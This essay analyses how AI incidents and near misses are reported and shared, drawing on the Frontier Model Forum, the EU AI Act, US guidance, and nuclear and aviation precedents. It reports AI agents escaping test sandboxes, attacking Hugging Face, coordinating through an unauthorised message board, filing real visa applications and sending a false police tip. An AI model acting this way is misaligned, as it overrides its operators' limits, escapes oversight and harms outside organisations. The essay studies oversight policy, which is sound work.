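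Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that assessors should publish as much evidence as possible. If they publish only verdicts, Cotra says, outsiders can't tell a rigorous assessor from a friendly one. Companies also learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the opposing case that some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

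That case applies much less to a confidential reader in government. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing material could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

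In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

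## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing inside the industry

White refused Byrne because the missing material could speed up other developers. Anthropic does tell other developers about some risks, though. In March 2025 it signed an agreement with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to share information about dangerous flaws and abilities in frontier models. Only the six companies take part.

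The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, settling what the companies could share took about a year of work with their experts and lawyers. Meanwhile, the Forum tried the easier step of alerting researchers at the other companies to findings that a member was publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

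### What members may share, and what they may do with it

Anything a member shares has to fit one of three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum set out in its May 2026 brief:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* in a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A member might share who is attacking and how.
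- *Capabilities of concern*, which could cause large-scale harm. Examples are help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and the ability to act autonomously.

None of the categories requires anyone to have been hurt. The hypothetical incident in which a coding agent used an employee's password would probably fit the third. The agent's developer could also share the two failed attempts and the engineer's guess about the cause, neither of which reached California, so competitors could in principle learn more about the incident than the state does.

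The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The brief lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, training safer models, planning for incidents, testing models, building safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring, and fixing a company's own vulnerabilities. A company that learns how a rival's model became good at hacking may use this to test its own model, but not to improve its hacking ability. The rule is sensible but probably hard to enforce, because engineers who read the report can't forget it when they return to other work.

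Telling a regulator about another member's near miss is not on the list. Going by the Forum's summary, a company alarmed by what a rival had told it could not report it to an agency on its own initiative. The full agreement may well have an exception for disclosures required by a court or by law, as confidentiality agreements usually do.

The public knows very little about the rest of the arrangement. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which is a concern whenever competitors exchange information privately. It has not explained whether recipients learn which company an item came from, how much of the original record they get, or who decides whether an item fits a category. Its *Publications* page, whose latest entry is from 31 July 2026, doesn't list the agreement.

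### An improvement nobody can check

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared material ranging from security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks to better safety protocols. It said the information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. In May, the brief made a stronger claim, that the information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Forum did not name any of the improvements, so readers can't tell whether something had changed in those three months or whether the Forum was just describing the same results more confidently.

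The claim could easily be true, because a company that receives a list of working jailbreaks can test its model against them the same day. The Forum has also used the shared material to produce test data and guidance on handling biology and hacking prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

But outsiders have nothing to check it against. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The Forum could clarify much of this without revealing any jailbreaks, for example by publishing how many items members shared, how many companies contributed, and how many times a recipient found the same flaw in its own model and fixed it. It could also disclose whether most of the items came from one company.

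### What reaches governments

As far as the public record shows, the Frontier Model Forum had no channel to governments by mid-2026. In February it aimed to build such channels "as needed", and in May it was still planning to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners". Two days after publishing the brief, it told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

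Many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to Congress by the Forum's executive director. At the hearing, Meserole contrasted these agreements, each between one company and the government, with the Forum's mechanism, which connects the companies to each other (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

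A government can learn through the two-way channels that a flaw exists without learning how common it is. Suppose all six companies find the same flaw and discuss it in the Forum, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to the government. The government then has an 88% chance of hearing about it from at least one company (1 − 0.7⁶). On average, though, it hears from fewer than two, and the chance that it hears from all six is less than one in a thousand. The government probably thinks the flaw affects one or two developers, even though all six companies know it affects the whole industry.

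The 88% is probably too high, because the companies' decisions won't be independent. Their lawyers have the same worries and may well reach the same answer. If all six always decide alike, the chance drops to 30%.

Few members had promised to give governments specific information. The Future of Life Institute looked at four members in 2025 and found relevant commitments from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not from OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic would notify a US government body if a model needed more than its "ASL-2" level of protection. Google DeepMind "aimed" to share information with the authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both commitments depend on how dangerous a model is, so they would not necessarily cover a near miss with a model that the company considers safe.

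State laws have since required reports of some incidents. Hoefer writes that in October 2026 a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

### The Forum's case for keeping sharing and reporting apart

The Frontier Model Forum thinks people confuse information sharing with incident reporting. Companies share information continually, in several directions, to learn from each other and prevent accidents. They report an incident once, to an authority, because it met the conditions in a law. A system built for one purpose may work badly for the other.

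Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum expects companies to withhold information if telling a competitor about a problem means they must also tell a regulator. It wants lawmakers to make sure taking part in a sharing scheme doesn't trigger a reporting duty by accident.

This is a reasonable point about drafting laws, and it is easy to satisfy. California's duty, for example, starts when a developer discovers an incident, whether or not it tells anyone else. The harder problem is that a company that quietly decides an event was not reportable runs a much bigger risk if it has shared a written description of the event with five competitors. Drafting can't completely remove that worry unless the law also protects companies that made an honest mistake about the threshold.

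The Forum warns that broad reporting duties would bury the reports that matter. It also argues that companies would interpret vague duties differently, so nobody could compare their reports. It would define reportable incidents narrowly, with advice from the companies that have to report them, and leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels. GovAI, by contrast, wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory.

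Which of them is right depends largely on how well an agency can sort the reports it receives. Suppose five near misses a year contain an important warning. A broad duty to report brings in 5,000 reports, including all five, but the staff can study only 500. If they choose at random, they will find one important report every two years on average. A narrow duty brings in 50 reports, including two of the five, and the staff can read them all, so they find four times as many important reports. But if a quick method of sorting puts four of the five among the 500 that the staff study, they will find twice as many under the broad duty as under the narrow one.

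Sorting the reports by severity would be a start, and software could do some of the first reading, as it did for METR at OpenAI. METR found errors in the AI-written summaries, which is a reason for the agency to keep the originals.

Two of the Forum's other points seem right regardless of one's view on near misses. First, a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the form requires a finished analysis of the cause. The European Commission's template already addresses this by staging the reports. Second, an agency that receives reports can't necessarily act on them, so governments have to pay for staff and procedures as well as a web portal.

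### Known to every rival and to no regulator

The objection to the Forum's plan is that early warnings would reach the companies but not governments. The Forum warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it. This applies to near misses in the United States, where no law requires anyone to report them to a regulator and the Forum's channel reaches only its members.

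The agents' message board that a team at OpenAI noticed in late May 2026 seems to fit the Forum's third category, which includes model autonomy. If OpenAI had told the other members in early June, five competitors could have checked their own systems for similar boards. But no official would have learned from the Forum that agents were cooperating without permission, and neither would Hugging Face, which is not a member. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI shared this at the time, because the Forum doesn't publish what its members share.

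Unlike a competitor, a regulator can also order a company to stop a test, warn firms outside the Forum, or notice that its own definition of an incident is missing the important cases. California's office can't notice what its definition misses if it sees only the incidents that the definition already covers.

At the June hearing, Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called for rules with real consequences and "no voluntary pledges". That goes too far if it means abandoning voluntary sharing. A competitor's engineers may understand a jailbreak within minutes, while an agency might take weeks to find the right person to read about it. The companies could share near misses with each other and send a copy to a regulator.

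According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum has already proposed a scheme like this for the results of biological safety tests. It has three tiers, meant to balance openness against the danger of spreading harmful knowledge. The tiers depend on the audience, starting with what the public should see. A similar scheme for near misses could give a regulator much more information than the public gets.

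### How the nuclear industry does it

The closest precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up in December 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. A similar event had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, both knew about the event, but the operators of Three Mile Island, who had a reactor of the same make, never got a clear warning. In March 1979 much the same sequence of events melted about half of the core there.

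This history supports the Forum's distinction between reporting and sharing. The regulator had been told, and it didn't help.

INPO collects accounts of unusual events and equipment failures from every commercial U.S. nuclear plant. Its analysts pick out the important ones and send the lessons to all the plants. INPO also sends teams of experts, including staff from other plants, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams check whether the plant has acted on earlier lessons and give it a confidential grade, which affects what its owner pays for insurance.

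INPO gives the NRC reports on significant events and access to the equipment-failure data. The NRC has used that data to publish industry-wide failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, so the public gets averages of data that the regulator can see in detail. NRC staff can also read INPO's inspection reports at the plants, but they don't normally take copies because the public might be able to request any copy in the agency's files.

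### *Critical Mass* and what the public may request

That worry led to a long court case. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on significant events. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. INPO had given the NRC the reports voluntarily, on condition that the NRC wouldn't release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information.

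The usual test for "confidential" came from a 1974 case, *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*. An agency could withhold commercial information if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court for the District of Columbia kept that test for information companies must provide, but adopted an easier one for information they volunteer. The agency can withhold volunteered information if the company wouldn't customarily release it to the public. INPO didn't release its reports, so the NRC won, by seven votes to four. The court treated the reports as volunteered even though the NRC had the power to demand them. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that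 the new test left judges no independent check on whether a company's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court threw out the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. The case arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request for figures on how much each shop received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the government's promise is necessary.

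After *Argus Leader*, a developer required to give a federal agency a near-miss report could claim much the same protection from public records requests as one that volunteered it. This weakens the argument for leaving near misses to voluntary channels, at least where the concern is public disclosure. It doesn't address the fear of fines or lawsuits.

Some doubt remains. Since 2016, FOIA has required agencies to release information unless they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests, which restores some of the inquiry the Supreme Court had dropped. An account of an agent's escape would also have to count as commercial information. It probably would, since the courts treated INPO's safety reports that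 way.

Meserole therefore had reason to ask Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies give agencies voluntarily. But a developer already has a fairly strong case for exemption if it keeps its near misses private and gets a written promise of confidentiality before reporting them to an agency. The exemption doesn't entitle an agency to withhold anything from Congress, so a committee could still ask for the reports.

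### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that the NRC doesn't depend on INPO. It has its own inspectors at the plants, and operators must report serious events to it within hours and many others within 60 days. Most of those reports are public, and INPO's analysts have used them since the beginning, so mandatory reporting evidently didn't stop the industry from sharing information.

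The inspectors can also read the plant's internal log of problems, which includes thousands of minor ones the operator doesn't have to report. No American regulator has staff with that kind of access inside an AI company.

| Who can learn of a near miss? | Nuclear plant | Forum member |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies | yes, if INPO finds it significant | yes, if the member shares it |
| Regulator | yes, from its own inspectors | only if the company chooses to tell it |
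| Public | if it meets a reporting threshold | only if somebody discloses it |

Inspectors sometimes miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant and INPO teams visited it.

INPO also inspects plants itself. An operator that wants to hide a problem has to hide it from a team of experts walking around the plant, and a poor grade costs it money. The Forum has described nothing like this, so it presumably knows only what its members decide to tell it.

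INPO covers every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States, while the Forum had six members in 2026 and had not yet carried out its plan to include other frontier developers. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which makes the Grok models, systematically shared such information with other companies. A flaw that all six members have fixed could still be present in Grok, or in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

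Nuclear companies also had much less to lose by being open with each other. When they founded INPO, most were regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by telling one in Ohio about a faulty valve. AI developers sell to the same customers worldwide, and a developer that frankly describes a dangerous capability reveals to competitors what its next model can do.

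## The European Union and the US federal government: official channels for AI reports

A developer can describe a dangerous capability to a regulator without helping a rival, because regulators don't sell AI models. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to a regulator. As of early December 2026, the US government mostly relies on asking developers to report.

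### Incidents with general-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, the class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires companies that provide such models to report serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

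Article 55 doesn't say how many days a company has to report or what a report must contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, specifies both. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it had only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

A signatory's first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence that the model was involved. The company also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. Until the incident is resolved, it sends an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. By then it must add a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns from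 its monitoring, such as data on near misses. If the company doesn't have some of this information yet, it must say so in the report, so the AI Office knows the information wasn't simply left out.

This form is much better than California's. If the invented incident with the employee's password had qualified, the AI Office would have learned the model's name and the suspected cause, and probably about the two failed attempts, but it might not have learned about the computing bill.

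Under the Code, though, near misses reach the AI Office only as background to a serious incident, so a company with fifty near misses and no serious incident has nothing to report.

What counts as serious is also in dispute. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The Commission has clarified that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. The Code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which also suggests that they count.

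OpenAI did notify the AI Office. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Under the Code, its first report would have been due by 25 July and an update about four weeks later, shortly before it published its technical report. A company that read the definition differently could have sent nothing, and the AI Office would have had no way to notice.

### The full model report and the public summary

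The Code also requires capability reports. Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it writes a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It gives the AI Office the full version, which it may redact only where national security law requires. (It can send an interim version and follow up within 15 working days if it is acting in good faith.)

The report has to include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice stops the company from picking flattering examples. But if a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five examples will show it. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

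The public gets a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| | Full model report | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | AI Office | anyone |
| Test results | detailed, with examples | high-level description |
| Safeguards | detailed | high-level description |
| Permitted cuts | only where national security law requires | anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

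In California, by contrast, even state officials get only a summary of the assessments of internal use. The EU has taken seriously the idea that secrecy justifies filtering what an agency publishes but not what it receives.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and lets them request only the information they strictly need. Neither Article 55 nor the Code obliges the AI Office to publish even an anonymised count of the incident reports it receives. A European legislator could therefore know less about the year's incidents than a Californian one, even though the AI Office knows far more.

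### High-risk systems

A high-risk system is one whose use could seriously affect people, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety component. Under Article 73, the provider of such a system reports serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. The report goes to the authority in the country where the incident happened.

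| | General-purpose model (Code of Practice) | High-risk system (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | national authority |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | no separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | at least every 4 weeks, then a final one | full report after an incomplete first one |

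These are outer limits. A provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

Article 73 also protects evidence. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule would be useful for general-purpose models too. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt its server in July, it left doubt about what had happened to the agents' old messages.

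Only the deadlines for general-purpose models matter much today. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponed rules include the criteria for classifying systems as high-risk, so Article 73 probably applies to very few systems so far.

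That leaves time to fix the guidance. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* objects that the Commission's draft assumes that a single agent fails once and causes a single harm. Anyone reporting an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved some 700 agents, would have to fit it into a form designed for one agent.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

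The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. They have a good case, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped, and most of them ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

There are two arguments against applying the exemption, but neither is conclusive. The first is that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the break-in affected a real company, Hugging Face. But the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to leave. The second argument is stronger. GPT-5.6, whose Sol version took part, had been public since 9 July, two days before the break-in. However,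 METR attributed only about 5% of the activity to Sol, so a report limited to that model would leave out most of the attack.

Article 55 also requires companies to assess risks that come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The AI Office could therefore ask what the escape implies for the models OpenAI sells in Europe, without having to show that the test itself was covered. It would probably get much of the same information.

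If the exemption covers these tests, the EU's binding duty does not apply to the best-known AI incidents of the year. Those incidents happened during testing at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

The EU AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

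The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by early December, although Fischer and Presta call this an investigation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

The Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. OpenAI didn't face that risk with its first notice if the law didn't require it, so its replies are likely to be more complete than the notice. The public hasn't seen the notice or the replies.

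### Washington's unpublished framework

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework for testing frontier models before release. Taking part is voluntary. On 4 August, the White House showed a version of the framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

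There may be good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but the case for keeping the list of topics secret seems weaker. If a developer publishes test results that leave out hacking, for example, a reader needs the framework to tell whether the company omitted the topic or the government never asked about it.

Even the companies may be unsure which models to submit. One of Axios's sources summarised the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". A prototype like the main one in the Hugging Face attack would presumably not go through a pre-release check, however the government defined a frontier model.

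In practice, the US government gets some detail. In June it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and worked with the company on their security before allowing their release. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI staff had known since May that agents were leaving each other messages, but it isn't public whether anyone told the officials.

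### Control incidents and near misses

In October, after more escapes came to light, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force (named after the administration's preferred term for advanced AI) demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Hoefer writes that at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for developers to do so.

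The demand has little legal basis, because no federal statute clearly requires such reports. According to Fischer and Presta, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for contracts and export licences may well treat a demand as an order, but it can still decide what counts as an incident and how much to write down.

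The day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A control incident occurs when an agent undermines its operator's limits or oversight through "significant uninstructed actions". The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, and whether the agent is in training, in a test or in use. A control near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

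The invented agent's 41-minute job would count as a control incident, and its two failed attempts would probably count as near misses. Agents' unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would also have been a control incident. The definition fits what went wrong in 2026 better than California's or the EU's, but the guidance is voluntary.

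The agencies advise developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list a shared severity score as future work. One company may call an incident "significant" when another would call it routine, so their counts wouldn't be comparable.

The word "uninstructed" may also cause trouble. If an outsider uses prompt injection, tricking an agent with hidden instructions on a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and not as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is sensible because the remedies differ, but a company often won't know on the first day which kind of event it has. The Super Intelligence Force's process is meant to cover hacks and jailbreaks too, so a company could reasonably report there first and let someone determine the category later.

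According to Hoefer, the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence, a reconstruction of what the agents did, root-cause analysis and after-action reports. It also sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. A developer that followed all of this would have a better record than any of the laws discussed so far requires, but would not have to share it.

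### When the clock starts

Anthropic's disclosures in October involved two delays, one in detection and one in reporting, and reporting deadlines affect only the second. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

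Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the false tip. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so a company could meet it and still report an event more than two months old. The police might have acted on the tip in the meantime. Better monitoring, rather than a stricter deadline, would have shortened the delay. Deadlines that start at discovery even give companies a slight incentive not to look for problems, since a company can't be late in reporting something it hasn't found.

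An Anthropic model's visa applications to the State Department show why the first delay matters. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form wouldn't load, so it used the real one. It filed applications in May and again in August, and the department processed none of them. If someone had noticed the May applications at once, they could have prevented the August ones.

OpenAI had the other kind of delay. According to Fischer and Presta, it waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached the Australian health service's statistics portal before telling the government. It later apologised for holding back preliminary findings until its internal investigation was complete. The EU's staged reports exist to avoid exactly that wait. (Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street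 Journal* asked.)

An agency could tell these failures apart if it asked when the event happened, when the company detected it, and when the company told the people affected. California's form asks only for the date of the incident, so the state can't see how long a company took to notice it or, unless the company volunteers that information, check whether the report was on time. If the Super Intelligence Force's new process asked for all three dates, officials could at least compare how quickly each company detects incidents. The word "immediately" is also unclear unless someone specifies which date it runs from.

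OpenAI's notice to Australia had another problem. The company sent it to a general public inbox.

### Reports that nobody puts together

A detailed report can reach the right official promptly and still be of little use if nobody compares it with others. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked at the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. They found no mechanism for aggregating related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. They cite Gomez and colleagues, who had found the same two gaps when comparing California's law with the AI Act. If nobody has to combine small incidents, presumably nobody has to combine them across companies.

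Suppose six developers test their agents in the same brand of sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agents. Each developer normally has a minor escape about once every two quarters. Then the sandbox's maker introduces a flaw in an update, and each developer has two escapes in the same quarter.

Two escapes don't look alarming to any one developer. If escapes are independent, a developer would see two or more by chance in about one of every eleven quarters. An analyst with all six files would see twelve escapes where she expected three, which would happen by chance about once in 14,000 quarters. She would look for a common cause, and the update would be an obvious place to start.

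Something like this is plausible, since Google's incident happened in an outside laboratory's test. If a laboratory tests several companies' models and makes the same mistake each time, each company sees only one accident and may blame its own model.

The opposite happened in the earlier example of five developers, where a pooled total concealed one developer's sixfold increase. Someone can see both patterns only by reading the separate reports together, with each company identified by name or at least by a consistent code.

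Some sequences of events would also be missed. An agent at one company might leave a stolen password on a public website, and an agent at another might find and use it. The first company would report a minor leak, if anything, and the second would report an ordinary break-in.

The EU is in the best position to notice such things. National authorities must report every serious incident with a high-risk system to the Commission, which already receives the reports on general-purpose models. Once Article 73 takes practical effect, the Commission will hold both sets of reports, though nobody there has a clear duty to combine them. Like everyone else, it doesn't see incidents below the reporting threshold.

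Elsewhere the reports are more scattered. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies involved had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and that reporting duties mostly follow channels borrowed from other laws. A bank might report an AI failure to a financial regulator and a hospital might report one to a health regulator, without either regulator learning that the same model caused both failures. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law.

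*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, reaches a similar view from a different sample. It assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as incident reporting and near-miss sharing. Sharing risk information across borders was among the clearest gaps.

The US federal government has barely begun this work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists sharing incident information and deciding who is responsible for what among the areas for future work.

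Johnson writes that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute alone recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten test runs. Matching thousands of events by hand would be impractical, but software can do a first pass if the reports share a few fields, such as the model, the sandbox, the type of access and the three dates.

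AI agents also cross borders more easily than reports about them do. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only where they have a confidentiality agreement. Until the EU and the US have one that covers these reports, an analyst on either side would have to rely on news coverage to learn what happened on the other.

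## Aviation: confidential reports and the 2025 Potomac collision

American aviation already has much of what AI reporting lacks. Pilots can report near misses with little fear of punishment, flight recorders capture some near misses automatically, and one organisation pools the data from more than 250 participants. But on 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Pilots and controllers had for years reported close calls near the airport where the jet was about to land, some on the approach to the same runway.

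### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then invited pilots and controllers to report such mistakes. They were wary, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation but couldn't punish anybody, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976.

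Anyone who works in aviation can file a report. Specialists at NASA read it, alert the people responsible if the hazard looks urgent, and may phone the reporter with questions. They then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details, and code the result so that people can find it in a public database. NASA returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name and phone number, and after that nobody can call to recover a fact the reporter left out.

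Federal regulations stop the FAA from using a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. When the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as radar, it normally waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no violation in the previous five years.

NASA's staff read every report but fully analyse only a minority, commonly quoted as about a fifth. The share varies with the budget and the number of reports, which has recently been around 100,000 a year. Staff choose the reports that look most important, so an unremarkable report about a recurring problem may never reach the database.

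The reports that do reach it keep a lot of detail. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the collision by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), includes an example from April 2024. A pilot landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington got an alert about a helicopter about 300 feet below, which controllers hadn't mentioned. The pilot suggested better separation between landing planes and helicopters that follow the river. The published text leaves out the airline, the flight number and the day.

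NASA can publish this much because it is hard to pick out one flight among the airport's roughly 24,000 commercial takeoffs and landings a month, but California's office has to keep each AI developer anonymous among only a handful.

### Does confidentiality bring in more reports?

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark. Before 2001, Danish controllers risked punishment for mistakes they reported, and journalists could request the reports. A law passed that year made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, except after accidents or serious misconduct. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

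That is a 65-fold increase, but it probably overstates the effect of confidentiality, because the same law made it an offence not to report. The two figures also seem to count different things. Naviair says reports of aircraft getting closer together than the rules allow rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, so the earlier figure may count only those reports while the later one counts reports of all kinds.

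By the break-even test described earlier, even a threefold increase is large enough to justify a filter that keeps more than a third of each report's content, whereas a 65-fold increase would justify one that keeps less than 2%. Denmark made reporting confidential and compulsory at the same time, so its experience supports doing both, but nobody can separate their effects.

### The airlines' programmes and their shared pool

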